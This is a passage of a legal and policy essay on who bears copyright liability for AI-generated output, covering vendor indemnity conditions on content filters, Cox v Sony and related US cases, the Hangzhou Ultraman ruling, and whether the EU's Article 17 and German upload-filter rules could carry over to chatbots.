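| Google Cloud's covered services | Not disabled, circumvented or disregarded | No list, but customers must heed Google's instructions and citations |

Microsoft is more relaxed about code because a programmer can often make a match lawful by following the licence attached to it, whereas song lyrics rarely come with such a licence. Microsoft used to be stricter about code. An older version of its terms, *GitHub Offerings*, withdrew protection from any Copilot customer that had not selected "Block". The present rule still leaves a gap because some programmers publish code without any licence. This generally means that nobody has permission to copy it, and GitHub has no licence to cite. Customers of the coding agent also seem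 to depend on the second option, because the agent cannot block matches. Someone at the customer's company has to read the logs and follow the licences in them.

Azure customers can show text to users immediately and run the filter afterwards, which makes a chatbot feel faster. If the filter then flags the text as protected material, Microsoft does not cover it against copyright claims.

Google adds a condition that resembles notice and takedown, under which it stops covering a customer that keeps using an output after the rightsholder complains. The songwriter's letter therefore has some force, even though no statute gives it any, because the party-planning company would lose its coverage by ignoring it.

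The other large vendors make similar promises. OpenAI's business terms exclude claims where the customer or its end users disabled, ignored or did not use relevant filtering or citation features, so a deployer could lose its protection because of something one of its users did. Amazon excludes customers that interfere with its filters or fail to enable them. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude uses that the customer knew or should have known would infringe. That wording is less precise, but it could well cover a company that had removed its safeguards and ignored complaints.

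### A publisher switches off text matching

Suppose a publisher builds a reading assistant on Azure OpenAI and wants readers to be able to request passages from the older books it still sells. The publisher holds the rights to these books, but the text filter sometimes blocks the passages because it recognises the words and has no information about who holds the rights. The publisher therefore switches the filter off. A reader then asks for the opening of a novel owned by a rival publisher, and the assistant prints three pages that the model has memorised.

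Under the contract, Microsoft does not have to defend the publisher, because the publisher disabled a filter while producing the disputed passage and did not have the text filter set to block, as Microsoft requires for open text generation. The publisher may also have to defend Microsoft if the rival sues both companies. If the publisher had left the filter on and met the other conditions, Microsoft would have had to defend it even though the passage got through.

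The rival never signed this contract, so it can sue whomever copyright law allows. The publisher is an obvious defendant because its service delivered the passage, but the rival could also sue OpenAI, which trained the model, and Microsoft, which ran it. In Munich it could rely on the ruling in GEMA's case against OpenAI, where the court treated memorisation in the model as copying. It could also sue the reader, though that would hardly be worth the cost. The contract only decides who reimburses whom after a claim. If the publisher goes bankrupt, its promise to defend Microsoft is worth little, and the rival can still sue the larger companies.

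Oddly, under the contract's first condition, the publisher loses its protection because it turned off the filter, even if that made no difference. Microsoft's filter looks for known lyrics, recipes and selected web content, and may never have covered the rival's novel. If it didn't, the pages would have appeared even with the filter on.

More careful settings do not clearly solve this. The publisher could run the filter in annotate mode and write software that releases matches from its own books and blocks the rest. That would be sensible, but Microsoft requires the filter itself to block matches, so the publisher would still lose Microsoft's protection. Alternatively, it could switch the filter off only for requests about particular backlist titles. This seems to meet the first condition for all other requests, since that condition concerns the output in dispute. The fifth condition is harder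 to meet because it requires the safeguards in the whole "offering" that delivered the output. A cautious publisher would ask Microsoft in writing whether it would still be protected.

### When a deployer becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility by role. It defines a "provider" as one who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A "deployer" is one who uses a system in their professional work. The party-planning company sells an app under its own brand, so the Act would usually treat it as the provider of that app. A hotel that used the app to plan weddings would be a deployer.

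A business takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then usually give the new one information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

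A different test applies to general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a business that modifies such a model should normally count as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few deployers will come near this threshold, and those that cross it have duties only for the modification.

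These rules make little difference to the publisher, because switching off a text filter uses no training compute and a reading assistant is not normally high-risk. The developer therefore keeps its duties as provider of the model, including the duty to have a copyright policy, even after the deployer removes the filter. Liability for an infringing output depends on copyright law, not on whether a business has acquired new duties under the Act.

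### The Hangzhou ruling on add-on models

Sometimes a deployer lets its users supply part of the model. In 2024, courts in Hangzhou, China, ruled in a lawsuit against a service that hosted add-on models, small files of extra parameters that adjust an image generator to draw a particular character or style. Users had trained add-ons on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, and shared them on the site, where other people used them to make new pictures. The plaintiff was the company that held the Chinese rights to Ultraman.

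The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the service had not directly infringed, because users had uploaded the pictures and trained the add-ons. But it found the service liable for helping them infringe, because Ultraman was famous, the add-ons were easy to see on the site, the service earned money from its users, and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent infringement. The service had to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,000. That December, a higher court in the city upheld the ruling.

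The Hangzhou ruling supports the case for deployer responsibility because the court judged the service on its own decisions about what to host, display and check. In the Viacom case, the American courts protected YouTube unless it knew of specific infringing clips. The Hangzhou court inferred that the service should have known about the infringement, largely because anyone would recognise Ultraman. This reasoning helps Ultraman's owner much more than it would help a songwriter whose work few people know.

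### Small deployers and the conditions they accept

Many deployers are not equipped for this responsibility. Even if the party-planning company leaves every Azure filter alone, it must also write a system instruction against infringement, test the app for copied material, deal with any significant copying it finds, and keep a report to give Microsoft if somebody sues. Otherwise it does not get Microsoft's protection. Microsoft supplies a sample instruction and testing guides, so a competent software firm could manage. But a three-person firm that rents a model for one feature may not know about these conditions, and Microsoft can add new ones with six months' notice.

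The company could instead buy a product with fixed safety systems. The company's protection would then be simpler, because these extra conditions do not apply, but it could not unblock the carols. Cloud companies could do more for small customers by covering the default configuration without asking them for further work, and requiring the tests and reports only from customers that change it.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) raises a different problem, that some deployers will not cooperate. The paper assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules when a model is in use. Major providers already had the technology for fifteen of them in commercial use, but the assessment holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has modest skills. An indemnity gives an established publisher, which has assets to lose, much more reason to cooperate than it gives the owner of a pirate lyrics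 site, who never expected Microsoft's help in court.

The more serious objection is that developers can use settings to shed responsibility. They write the terms, decide which options exist and know far more than deployers do about how the model behaves. Their consumer contracts give some grounds for suspicion. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as of 6 November 2025. Two people annotated each service's terms using 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements. All six providers made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules, although users had no control over how the model worked and little information about it.

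Pandit and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of 13 providers by Edwards and colleagues, who found that the providers' terms unconditionally put the risk of copyright infringement on the user. Edwards and colleagues thought the providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like the hosting services that the DMCA protects. That description is too generous, because the providers' own models generate the output.

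Neither finding covers how the same companies treat businesses, because Pandit and colleagues left out enterprise services. The indemnities suggest that they treat large customers better, since customers with bargaining power get a conditional promise of protection and individuals often get none. For example, when GitHub extended its protection to features still in preview, its *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) included businesses with volume agreements but not individual users.

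A fairer contract would withdraw protection only when the customer's choice affected the outcome. In the publisher's case, Microsoft could run the three disputed pages through the filter that the publisher had switched off. If the filter would have blocked them, the publisher should pay. Otherwise, the setting did not cause the problem, and Microsoft should defend the publisher as it would any other customer. The test would be easy, at least if Microsoft kept old versions of the filter. Microsoft should also be the one to run it, since the publisher cannot know which texts the filter contained.

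## The case for leaving control and liability with users

In the party app, the developer and the party-planning company supplied a tool that can write invitations and plan menus, and one user got song lyrics from it without paying. Digital-rights groups and defenders of general-purpose technology think the law should hold users liable when they infringe, and let people decide for themselves whether a filter runs on the tools they use.

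When the US Copyright Office asked who should be liable for infringing AI output, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, took a position close to leaving liability with users. In *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023), it said a user should be liable if they have a particular work in mind and manage to prompt a copy of it. This can happen even when the work isn't in the training data, because a determined user can get a model to produce something very similar. EFF thought developers and deployers should seldom be liable, because their systems rarely produce infringing copies and have many lawful uses.

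Free-speech groups make a similar argument. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) compares AI to a pen or a keyboard and argues that a person who commits fraud is liable whichever tool they used. FIRE also warns that developers who are liable for other people's acts will suppress lawful outputs to protect themselves.

Supporters can add that much of what people generate never leaves the conversation. A parent who prints one verse for a child's birthday does the songwriter far less harm than someone who posts ten thousand sets of lyrics on a website, which the songwriter can find. This is a good reason to concentrate enforcement on people who publish, but it is weaker as a legal defence. US copyright covers copying as well as distribution, so a private copy still needs an exception such as fair use.

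The constitutional argument for this view helps users less than it might seem to. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects both the public's right to receive AI output and companies' choices about their guardrails. These interests conflict when a user wants a filter off and the company wants it on. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it could protect a company that offers an off switch but would equally protect one that refuses.

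### From the video recorder to file sharing

American copyright law already has rules for tools with both lawful and unlawful uses. The latest decision on them, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), relies mainly on two older cases.

In Sony v Universal (1984), copyright owners sued the maker and retailers of the Betamax, a home video recorder. Buyers could use it to record television programmes to watch later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful, or to copy programmes for sale. A lower court had held the maker liable, partly because it thought infringement was the recorder's main or most conspicuous use. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026)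 traces this rule to patent law, which protects people who sell ordinary goods that a buyer might use to infringe.

The file-sharing companies in MGM v Grokster (2005) also had a product with lawful uses, but they promoted it as a way to infringe. They advertised to former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, and their revenue depended on heavy use of the software. They declined to filter out infringing files. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducement, meaning actively encouraging others to infringe.

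The missing filter counted as evidence in Grokster only because there was other evidence of encouragement. The Court added in a footnote that a company would not be liable merely for failing to take steps to prevent infringement.

### Cox v Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music Entertainment and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to look for illegal file sharing, and the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Each notice identified an internet address on Cox's network that someone had apparently used to infringe copyright. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service, and could close an account after thirteen notices. In that period, it closed only 32 accounts for infringement but cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement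 identified in the notices.

A jury found Cox wilfully liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. It found Cox contributorily liable for helping subscribers infringe, and vicariously liable for profiting directly from infringement it could have stopped. An appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online. It upheld the contributory claim because Cox had kept serving people it knew were infringing.

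On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough, even if the provider does little about it. The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seems to have rejected the older test, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

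Sony objected that the DMCA's safe harbours would be pointless if internet providers had no liability to escape. Thomas answered that the statute creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out other theories of liability without good reason. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted infringement. Under that test, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. Cox lacked such knowledge because a notice identified only an internet connection, which might serve a whole household or college dormitory, and not the person who had downloaded the music.

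Sotomayor also warned that internet providers now have little reason to act against piracy. In her example, a provider could sell a connection without risking liability even if the customer says a more scrupulous company has just cut him off after years of infringement.

Her approach would be harder on AI companies than on Cox. A chatbot service often has an account for each user and can keep the prompts, so it may know who asked for which song. But only two justices took this approach, and under the majority's test that knowledge would not make a company liable unless it induced infringement or tailored its service to it.

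### When an off switch is neutral

American courts do not seem to have ruled yet on a switch that turns off a copyright filter, so applying Cox to such a switch is an inference, with some support from a few early decisions on other products.

Giving users a plain switch to turn off a copyright filter ought not to affect a company's liability. Suppose a party app's filter is on by default, and users can turn it off with a switch labelled "Stop blocking text that matches known works". They could have legitimate reasons to do so, such as printing old carols or quoting a few lines in a review. If a company is not contributorily liable merely for having no filter, it would be odd to make it liable for supplying one that users can turn off.

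A rightsholder could reply that adding a switch is an action, whereas Cox only failed to act. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts that product design and internal messages will matter as evidence of intent. The switch would be much harder to defend if a product manager had written in an email that the company should add it because customers want free song lyrics.

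Advertising can turn a neutral switch for disabling a filter into inducement. "Turn off the filter to quote from your own book" encourages a lawful use, but "Turn off the filter and get the words to any song free" encourages infringement and is close to what the file-sharing companies did in Grokster. An advertisement for an "uncensored" model is harder to judge, since some customers only want violent fiction. A court would probably look at the rest of the campaign, including its audience and examples.

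A company may induce infringement without advertising at all. Three authors allege that the chipmaker NVIDIA gave customers scripts, or short programs, for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) argued that the scripts belonged to a general-purpose toolkit for building AI models and that the authors had not alleged that it promoted infringement. In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory infringement claim continue. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he treated advertising as only one example of inducement and examined the scripts themselves rather than the whole toolkit. The authors alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. A judge assumes that such allegations are true at this stage, so NVIDIA could still win.

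The songwriter could use this reasoning to ask a court to judge the switch separately from the rest of the party app. The court would probably allow the general switch because it also unblocks carols and quotations. It would be much more likely to rule against a button that unblocked only current hits in an app with no licence for them.

### A service that runs mostly unfiltered

Even if 90% of the app's users turned the filter off, that alone would not make the service tailored to infringement. In the Betamax decision, the Court considered what the recorder was capable of, and protected it even though a lower court had thought infringement was its main use. The 90% figure is also weak evidence of infringement, because most of those users may be writing party invitations that no filter would have blocked.

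The case for leaving control and liability with users changes if a product has no substantial lawful use. Fenwick's *Knew It But Didn't Stop It*, a law firm's guide to the decision, gives the example of a technology whose only purpose is to obtain newly released films without permission. A site that only printed unlicensed lyrics, and worked only with its filter off, would be similar, but the party app has substantial lawful uses.

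The outcome is less clear if the songwriter complains and the company leaves the switch alone. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a photographer who says that Twitter ignored more than 100 takedown notices. A judge let the photographer's claims continue, distinguishing Cox because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. But eBay defeated a claim from a man who wanted it to permanently bar infringing karaoke machines from its site. The court held that knowingly leaving listings up was not inducement, as the law professor Eric Goldman explains in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*. The eBay ruling is easier to reconcile with Cox, since the Supreme Court said that liability cannot rest only on knowledge and insufficient action.

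Charging for the switch creates another risk, because the Supreme Court did not review vicarious liability. Cox defeated that claim in the appeals court because it charged a flat fee. A chatbot company that charged an extra five dollars a month for unfiltered output would earn income from the setting, and it could turn the filter back on at any time. The songwriter would still have to show that infringement attracted customers. Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA because the authors suing it did not allege that infringement attracted customers or that NVIDIA could stop its customers from infringing, though he let them try again.

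Cox has already changed what rightsholders claim. In July 2026, a group of plaintiffs that includes the news publisher Advance Local Media dropped its contributory infringement claim against an AI company. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports this and predicts that most similar claims will fail. Midjourney is also relying on Cox to contest the film studios' contributory claim, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

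### When the company makes the copy

None of this helps a company if a court finds that it made the copy itself, because Cox concerns liability for somebody else's infringement. In a statement quoted in TorrentFreak's *Supreme Court Wipes Out Record Labels' $1 Billion Piracy Judgment Against Cox*, the Recording Industry Association of America called the decision narrow because it covers defendants that do not themselves copy, host or distribute infringing material. The distinction is sound, even though it serves record labels' interests, since a chatbot company generates the lyrics itself.

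Quinn Emanuel's *Today's Decision on Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, another law firm's analysis, describes direct liability for AI companies as unsettled. One way to approach the question is to ask whether the user is more like someone operating a photocopier, who chooses exactly what to copy, or someone commissioning a painting, who gives only general directions.

The U.S. Copyright Office has explained why people who prompt AI may not own the results by comparing these users to people who commission an artist. An article in the National Law Review suggests that users with too little control to be authors may also have too little control to be direct infringers, except when their prompts are designed to draw out a particular work. Pager, a legal scholar, similarly thinks that a user's liability will usually depend on the prompt and the intention behind it.

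On this approach, a user who types "Print the full lyrics of this song" resembles the person at the photocopier, but one who types "Write me a sad song about rain" does not. A Munich court, however, held OpenAI responsible even for output that users had requested with simple prompts. American law also allows for more than one direct infringer, so if the user and the company both took part in making the copy, the songwriter could try to hold each of them directly liable.

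### Models on the user's own computer

A developer cannot enforce its restrictions on a published model that someone runs at home. That person can leave out the developer's filters and undo some of the model's trained refusals, and the developer has no record of their requests. If the developer later discovers that the model prints the lyrics of a hit song, it can publish a safer version but cannot replace the copies people already have.

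A law that required every AI service to keep its filter on would miss some of the people most determined to infringe, because they can run a model themselves. It could still affect many casual users, since running a capable model takes suitable hardware and some technical skill. But the more lawful material hosted services block, the more reason ordinary users have to learn to run their own models.

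Secondary liability is also harder to establish here. The developer supplies something much like a video recorder, and the user makes the copies at home. EFF argued that truly open models are even more likely than closed ones to have substantial lawful uses, because people can study and modify them. People can also modify them to infringe, but the Betamax test protects a product with substantial lawful uses even if it also has unlawful ones. A developer that advertised its model as a source of free novels could still be liable for inducement.

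Cox would be no defence if a court treated the published parameters themselves as a copy of the song. But even a successful lawsuit would not add a filter to copies of the model that people had already downloaded. The user may be the only person a court can usefully order to stop infringing with those copies.

### Users who do not know they are copying

A user who asks an app to copy a famous song can be responsible for the copying, but most people cannot recognise a work they have never heard. If a user asks the party app for an original birthday song and it returns a chorus by a songwriter with a few hundred listeners, the user has no reason to suspect that it was copied.

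EFF argues that this user has not infringed, because only someone who carries out the copying can infringe, and the user was not trying to copy any particular work. EFF thought creating a class of unwitting infringers would be "dangerous and unfair." Its position seems fair, but it is not a settled rule. American copyright law generally does not require an intention to infringe, although a court can award lower damages against someone who had no reason to know they were infringing.

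EFF's answer also leaves the songwriter with little recourse. A company can be secondarily liable only if someone else has infringed. If the user has not infringed, the songwriter has to prove that the company itself made the copy. If a court rejects that claim too, the songwriter recovers nothing.

EFF considered this problem small. In 2023 it described memorisation as rare and thought a user would probably have to seek out an infringing copy. Pager has since pointed to studies that found output substantially similar to existing works with "nontrivial frequency". Hardly anyone would redesign copyright law if accidental copying were extremely rare, but the gap is harder to accept if it is common.

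GitHub Copilot can already show programmers where matching code came from instead of hiding the code, and a chatbot could do the same with lyrics. If a user then turned the filter off, the chatbot would stop blocking matching lyrics but still warn about them. A user who saw the warning and published the song anyway could hardly claim ignorance. Supporters of user control therefore have a good reason to want matching software, so long as it informs users and leaves the decision to them. It would not protect every songwriter, since a little-known chorus may not be in the database.

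### Suing individuals

The music industry has tried making individual users pay. From 2003 to 2008, American record companies sued roughly 35,000 people over file sharing. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Joel Tenenbaum, a student who went to trial, lost and was left owing $675,000 for 30 songs.

The campaign did not stop file sharing. In Cox, the Supreme Court accepted that copyright owners can sue individuals but said that online infringement is so widespread that doing so "does little to stem the tide". This is why Sony and the other labels turned to internet providers. The ruling has made claims against providers harder to win, so rightsholders could return to suing individuals, even though that failed before.

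Pursuing individual users would probably work even less well with AI than it did with file sharing. File sharers offered songs to strangers, which let MarkMonitor trace their internet addresses. Someone who asks a chatbot for lyrics makes no such offer, and someone who runs a model at home doesn't even need to be online. A songwriter could ask a court to make a chatbot company hand over its records, but that would mean searching through many innocent people's conversations to find a few infringers.

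Defenders of user responsibility can reply that rightsholders don't need to pursue every infringer. Rightsholders can sue people who sell copied songs or post them in bulk, and send notices to the sites that host the copies. That would deal with much of the most damaging infringement without making every chatbot company inspect what its customers write. When EFF welcomed the Cox decision, it argued that broader liability pushes companies to police their users too heavily or withdraw useful services.

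But this approach leaves most private copying unchecked. A person who can read a whole novel in a chat window may never buy it, and the novelist will probably never find out.

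## The case for legal rules on what filters may block

A developer that fears lawsuits tends to block too much, and a user who wants free lyrics would rather the filter blocked nothing. Many European copyright scholars and civil-society groups therefore think the law, rather than developers, deployers or users alone, should decide what a filter must stop and what it must let through. They think it should also give rightsholders and users a way to challenge the filter's mistakes.

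After a bitter argument, the EU tried setting legal rules on what upload platforms' filters may block. *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* recounts that critics expected the draft law to make platforms install filters that would block lawful uploads and discourage free expression. Legislators still passed the law, but added protections for users first.

### Article 17

Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive covers commercial platforms, such as YouTube, that host large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by their users. Brieske and Peukert explain in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* that these platforms are directly liable for infringing uploads unless they meet three conditions. A platform must make its best efforts to get permission from rightsholders and to keep out works they have identified to it. It must also take down infringing material after a notice and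 try to stop it coming back.

Earlier EU law required less of platforms. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court of Justice held that a platform was generally not liable for uploads unless it contributed to the infringement. A platform did so, for example, if it knew that infringement was common but did not take the measures a diligent operator would use to counter it "credibly and effectively". Advocate General Szpunar's test for chatbot providers uses almost the same words.

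Article 17 also limits what platforms may block. The measures they take with rightsholders must not block lawful uploads, and every member state must let users upload quotations, criticism, reviews, caricatures, parodies and pastiches (works that openly imitate or borrow from others). Platforms must tell users about these exceptions and run a fast complaint procedure in which a person reviews the decision to block. The directive does not explain how a filter should tell a parody from the original song.

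### Poland v Parliament and Council

In 2019 Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the filtering duties, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. The Court rejected the challenge in April 2022 but accepted much of Poland's argument. Its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) found that large platforms cannot in practice meet their duties without automatic filters, and that this restricts what users can say. The restriction is lawful only because the directive has safeguards. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would violate freedom of expression.

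The Court also held that platforms cannot be required to block material if they would have to make their own legal assessment to find it unlawful. A filter can easily handle a complete copy of a film, but not a film review that includes several clips. Brieske and Peukert read the ruling, together with the European Commission's guidance, as meaning that a complaint procedure alone is not enough and that ambiguous uploads should go online first, with any dispute handled afterward.

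The Court settled that platforms' duty to leave lawful material up comes before their duty to block infringing material. Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17*, a 2024 retrospective, explains that platforms must succeed in leaving lawful material up but only have to make their best efforts to block infringing material. The Court did not set a maximum error rate, and it left the details to national law.

### How the German Act works

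Germany had already turned these principles into rules that software can apply. The *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), its act on the copyright liability of upload platforms, sorts matching uploads by how much of a work they use.

| What the upload uses | What happens when the filter finds a match |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds of a film or recording, 160 characters of a text or 125 kilobytes of an image | It goes online automatically |
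| More than that, but less than half of the work | It goes online if the user flags it as lawful |
| Half of the work or more | The platform blocks it, and the user can complain |

The first two rows apply only if the user has combined the work with other material. The short uses in the first row must also contain less than half of the work and earn little or no money. The half-work limit does not apply to images, so a meme can use a whole photograph.

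Sag's example of a plainly fair use is the Bush and Blair video, which includes about a minute of "Endless Love". A user in Germany might upload it to a platform that has a reference file for the song but none for the footage. A minute is too long for a minor use, but it is less than half of the song, and the user has combined it with other material. Before blocking the video, the platform must tell her that the record company wants it blocked and that she needs a legal exception to publish it. It must also let her flag the video as lawful. If she flags it as a parody, it goes online.

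The platform must then immediately tell the record company, which can file a complaint with reasons. The platform has to hear both sides, and an impartial person must decide within a week. During that time, the platform is not liable for the video but owes the song's authors a reasonable fee, which only a collecting society can claim. The user has less protection, because the Act would shield her from liability until the complaint was settled if her use were minor, but does not do so for a video she has flagged.

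The record company can also get the video blocked faster if the platform recognises it as a trusted rightsholder. Someone at the company can review the video and declare that it is probably unlawful and seriously harms sales of the song. The platform must then block the video at once until the complaint is decided. Immediate blocking might be easy to justify for the best scenes of a new film, but much harder for a minute of an old song in a political joke.

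Sag's other video, which plays the whole recording over peaceful scenery, does not reach this stage because the platform blocks it for using more than half of the song. The German rules therefore produce the result Sag wanted for both videos without requiring software to interpret either one.

The Act penalises people who abuse the system. A platform must temporarily exclude anyone who repeatedly claims other people's works or public-domain works as their own. A user who repeatedly flags uploads falsely loses the right to flag. A claimant who deliberately or carelessly makes a false claim owes damages to the platform and the user. If the false claim was to a public-domain work, the platform must also do its best to ensure that the work is not blocked again.

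### Implementation in 2026

Few countries followed Germany. In *The Post-DSM Copyright Report*, written for the digital-rights group COMMUNIA, Nobre (2026) compared national laws and found that only Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany and Sweden had specific safeguards that apply before a platform blocks something. Nineteen countries had mostly restated the directive's general rule, and Italy, Lithuania and Spain had no such safeguard. Nobre relied partly on automated translations and did not systematically check the results with national experts, so a few countries may be in the wrong group, but the overall pattern is clear.

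European Pirates' *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026), a submission from a European political party, complains that the same upload may be protected in one country and suppressed in another. The Commission is reviewing the directive and may propose new legislation. Its call for evidence closed on 10 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes call for evidence* (2026).

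There is little evidence that the safeguards work, even where they exist. Brieske and Peukert collected 514 documents from eight platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and TikTok, in four rounds between July and November 2021, as the German Act came into force. They checked six duties and found that no platform had publicly complied with all of them. Every platform had a complaint procedure and most had filters, but none clearly offered the option to flag an upload before it was blocked. They did not upload test videos, so some platforms may have done more than they announced, though users can hardly use a flagging option they have not been told about.

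Brieske and Peukert blame the unequal penalties. A platform that fails to block infringing material can owe the rightsholder damages. If it repeatedly blocks lawful material, a users' association can ask a court to make it stop, but the Act provides no comparable damages for users. They warn that the Act might turn out to be a "toothless tiger" for users, and recommend public sanctions.

Their snapshot is now five years old, and YouTube has changed since. In September 2022 it introduced a faster appeal for uploads that its filter had blocked, which the Wolters Kluwer retrospective describes as a likely response to laws like Germany's. The directive also spread the legal right to make parodies. Nine countries had fully adopted that exception before the directive, and by 2024, 23 of the 26 countries that had implemented the directive had fully adopted it. That is a real gain for users, although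 it doesn't show how often platforms leave parodies up.

### What would carry over to AI

The length thresholds would be the easiest part to copy. A chatbot could let through up to 160 characters of a song, roughly four short lines, if the excerpt was part of a longer answer and less than half of the lyrics. GitHub Copilot's filter already has a similar threshold, but GitHub chose it and can change it. A legal threshold would give users a minimum that no company could lower.

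The technology to filter copyrighted text exists, at least for exact quotations. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a system that checks a model's output against a collection of protected texts and rewrites long quotations. The system reduced verbatim copying but did not solve the problem of paraphrase. Some of the passages it could not rewrite consisted of names, which shows that a filter can restrict words nobody owns.

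A threshold for chatbots would also need a rule for counting how much of a work the chatbot reproduces across a conversation, and perhaps across an account. An uploaded fifteen-second clip of a song has a fixed length, but a chatbot user can ask for four lines, and then the next four.

Flags would work less well for chatbots than on platforms, where the rightsholder can watch a flagged video and object. If a chatbot user ticks a box marked "quotation for a review", nobody else sees the output, and telling the songwriter about it would expose a private conversation. The user could therefore lie with little risk. A deployer's flag would be more credible. The party-planning company could declare that it has a licence for a particular song and keep the licence on file. If an inspection showed that it had lied, it could lose the right to make such declarations.

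The complaint process would also need to change. A week is a reasonable time to decide whether a video stays up, but it is too long for someone who needs a carol for a party tonight. But if an impartial reviewer found that the carol was in the public domain, the company could remove it from the filter's list for everyone, much as the German Act requires after a false claim. This is probably the most useful German rule for AI, because public-domain songs stay lawful to print whatever the user wants them for.

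The EU's Digital Services Act, its general law on online platforms, has other rules that could be borrowed. It requires platforms to give reasons when they remove something, to handle complaints without relying only on software, and to cooperate with certified outside bodies that settle disputes. They must also suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices. The largest platforms have to pay for independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to data. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) says that users filed 165 million internal appeals in two years and that 30% led to reversals. Those appeals covered all kinds of content, so the figures are weak evidence about copyright filters.

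Audits would suit AI better than they suit platforms, because an auditor can generate the test material without using real users' conversations. The auditor could ask a chatbot for a hundred carols, a hundred short quotations and a hundred current hits, then publish how often the filter was wrong in each group.

Other parts of the German design depend on having a finished upload and a reference file. The threshold of "less than half of the work" can be applied to a recording, but it is hard to apply to a picture of Darth Vader in a new pose. De Cock (2025) argues in *From Upload to Output Filters?* that purpose is also harder to judge, because a filter checks the answer before anyone has used it. De Cock lobbies for technology companies as well as non-profits, but her argument is sound for parody and criticism. It is weaker for a request to print a current hit song in full, since few purposes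 would make that lawful without a licence.

Better software may not solve this soon. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested an automated tool that scores output against concepts from EU copyright law. After further training, the models often embedded exact fragments of the source text in their answers, and the tool's score for lawful quotation rose. The tool could detect original wording inside a new passage, but it did not check every legal condition for quotation, such as whether the amount quoted was proportionate. A filter that relied on such a score might allow the copying it was meant to block.

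The parody exception may not cover AI output either. Nobre reports that Austria, Cyprus, Denmark, Italy and Sweden limited it to uses on upload platforms. Someone who printed a chatbot-written parody on a birthday card would have no explicit protection in those countries. The countries would have to widen the exception before they could sensibly require AI developers to respect it.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

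The first real dispute over AI filters in the EU was about the Commission's code of practice. A draft asked developers to make their best efforts to stop models producing output "identical or recognizably similar" to protected works in their training data. De Cock wanted the measure deleted and asked policymakers to reject all copyright filters on AI output. COMMUNIA's *Submission to the CSPLA questionnaire on AI-generated outputs* (2025) says the final code dropped the link between similarity and infringement, and COMMUNIA claims some credit for this. The change matters to anyone who writes in a familiar style, because it is lawful to resemble a work, though it may be unlawful to copy its protected expression.

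COMMUNIA also opposes making deployers filter output unless the law protects users' rights at the same time. It argues that the AI Act's copyright duty applies only to model providers, so regulators cannot use it to require deployers to filter.

In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Chuqi Feng, a doctoral researcher in Munich, proposes putting more responsibility on services that face the public. A provider would normally have to act once a rightsholder or a trusted outside body reported a specific infringement, and would then have to stop the output from appearing again. Services with a higher risk of infringement, like the Hangzhou site that hosted Ultraman add-ons, might have to look for infringements themselves. Developers that sell models to businesses or publish them openly would have no duty to filter outputs.

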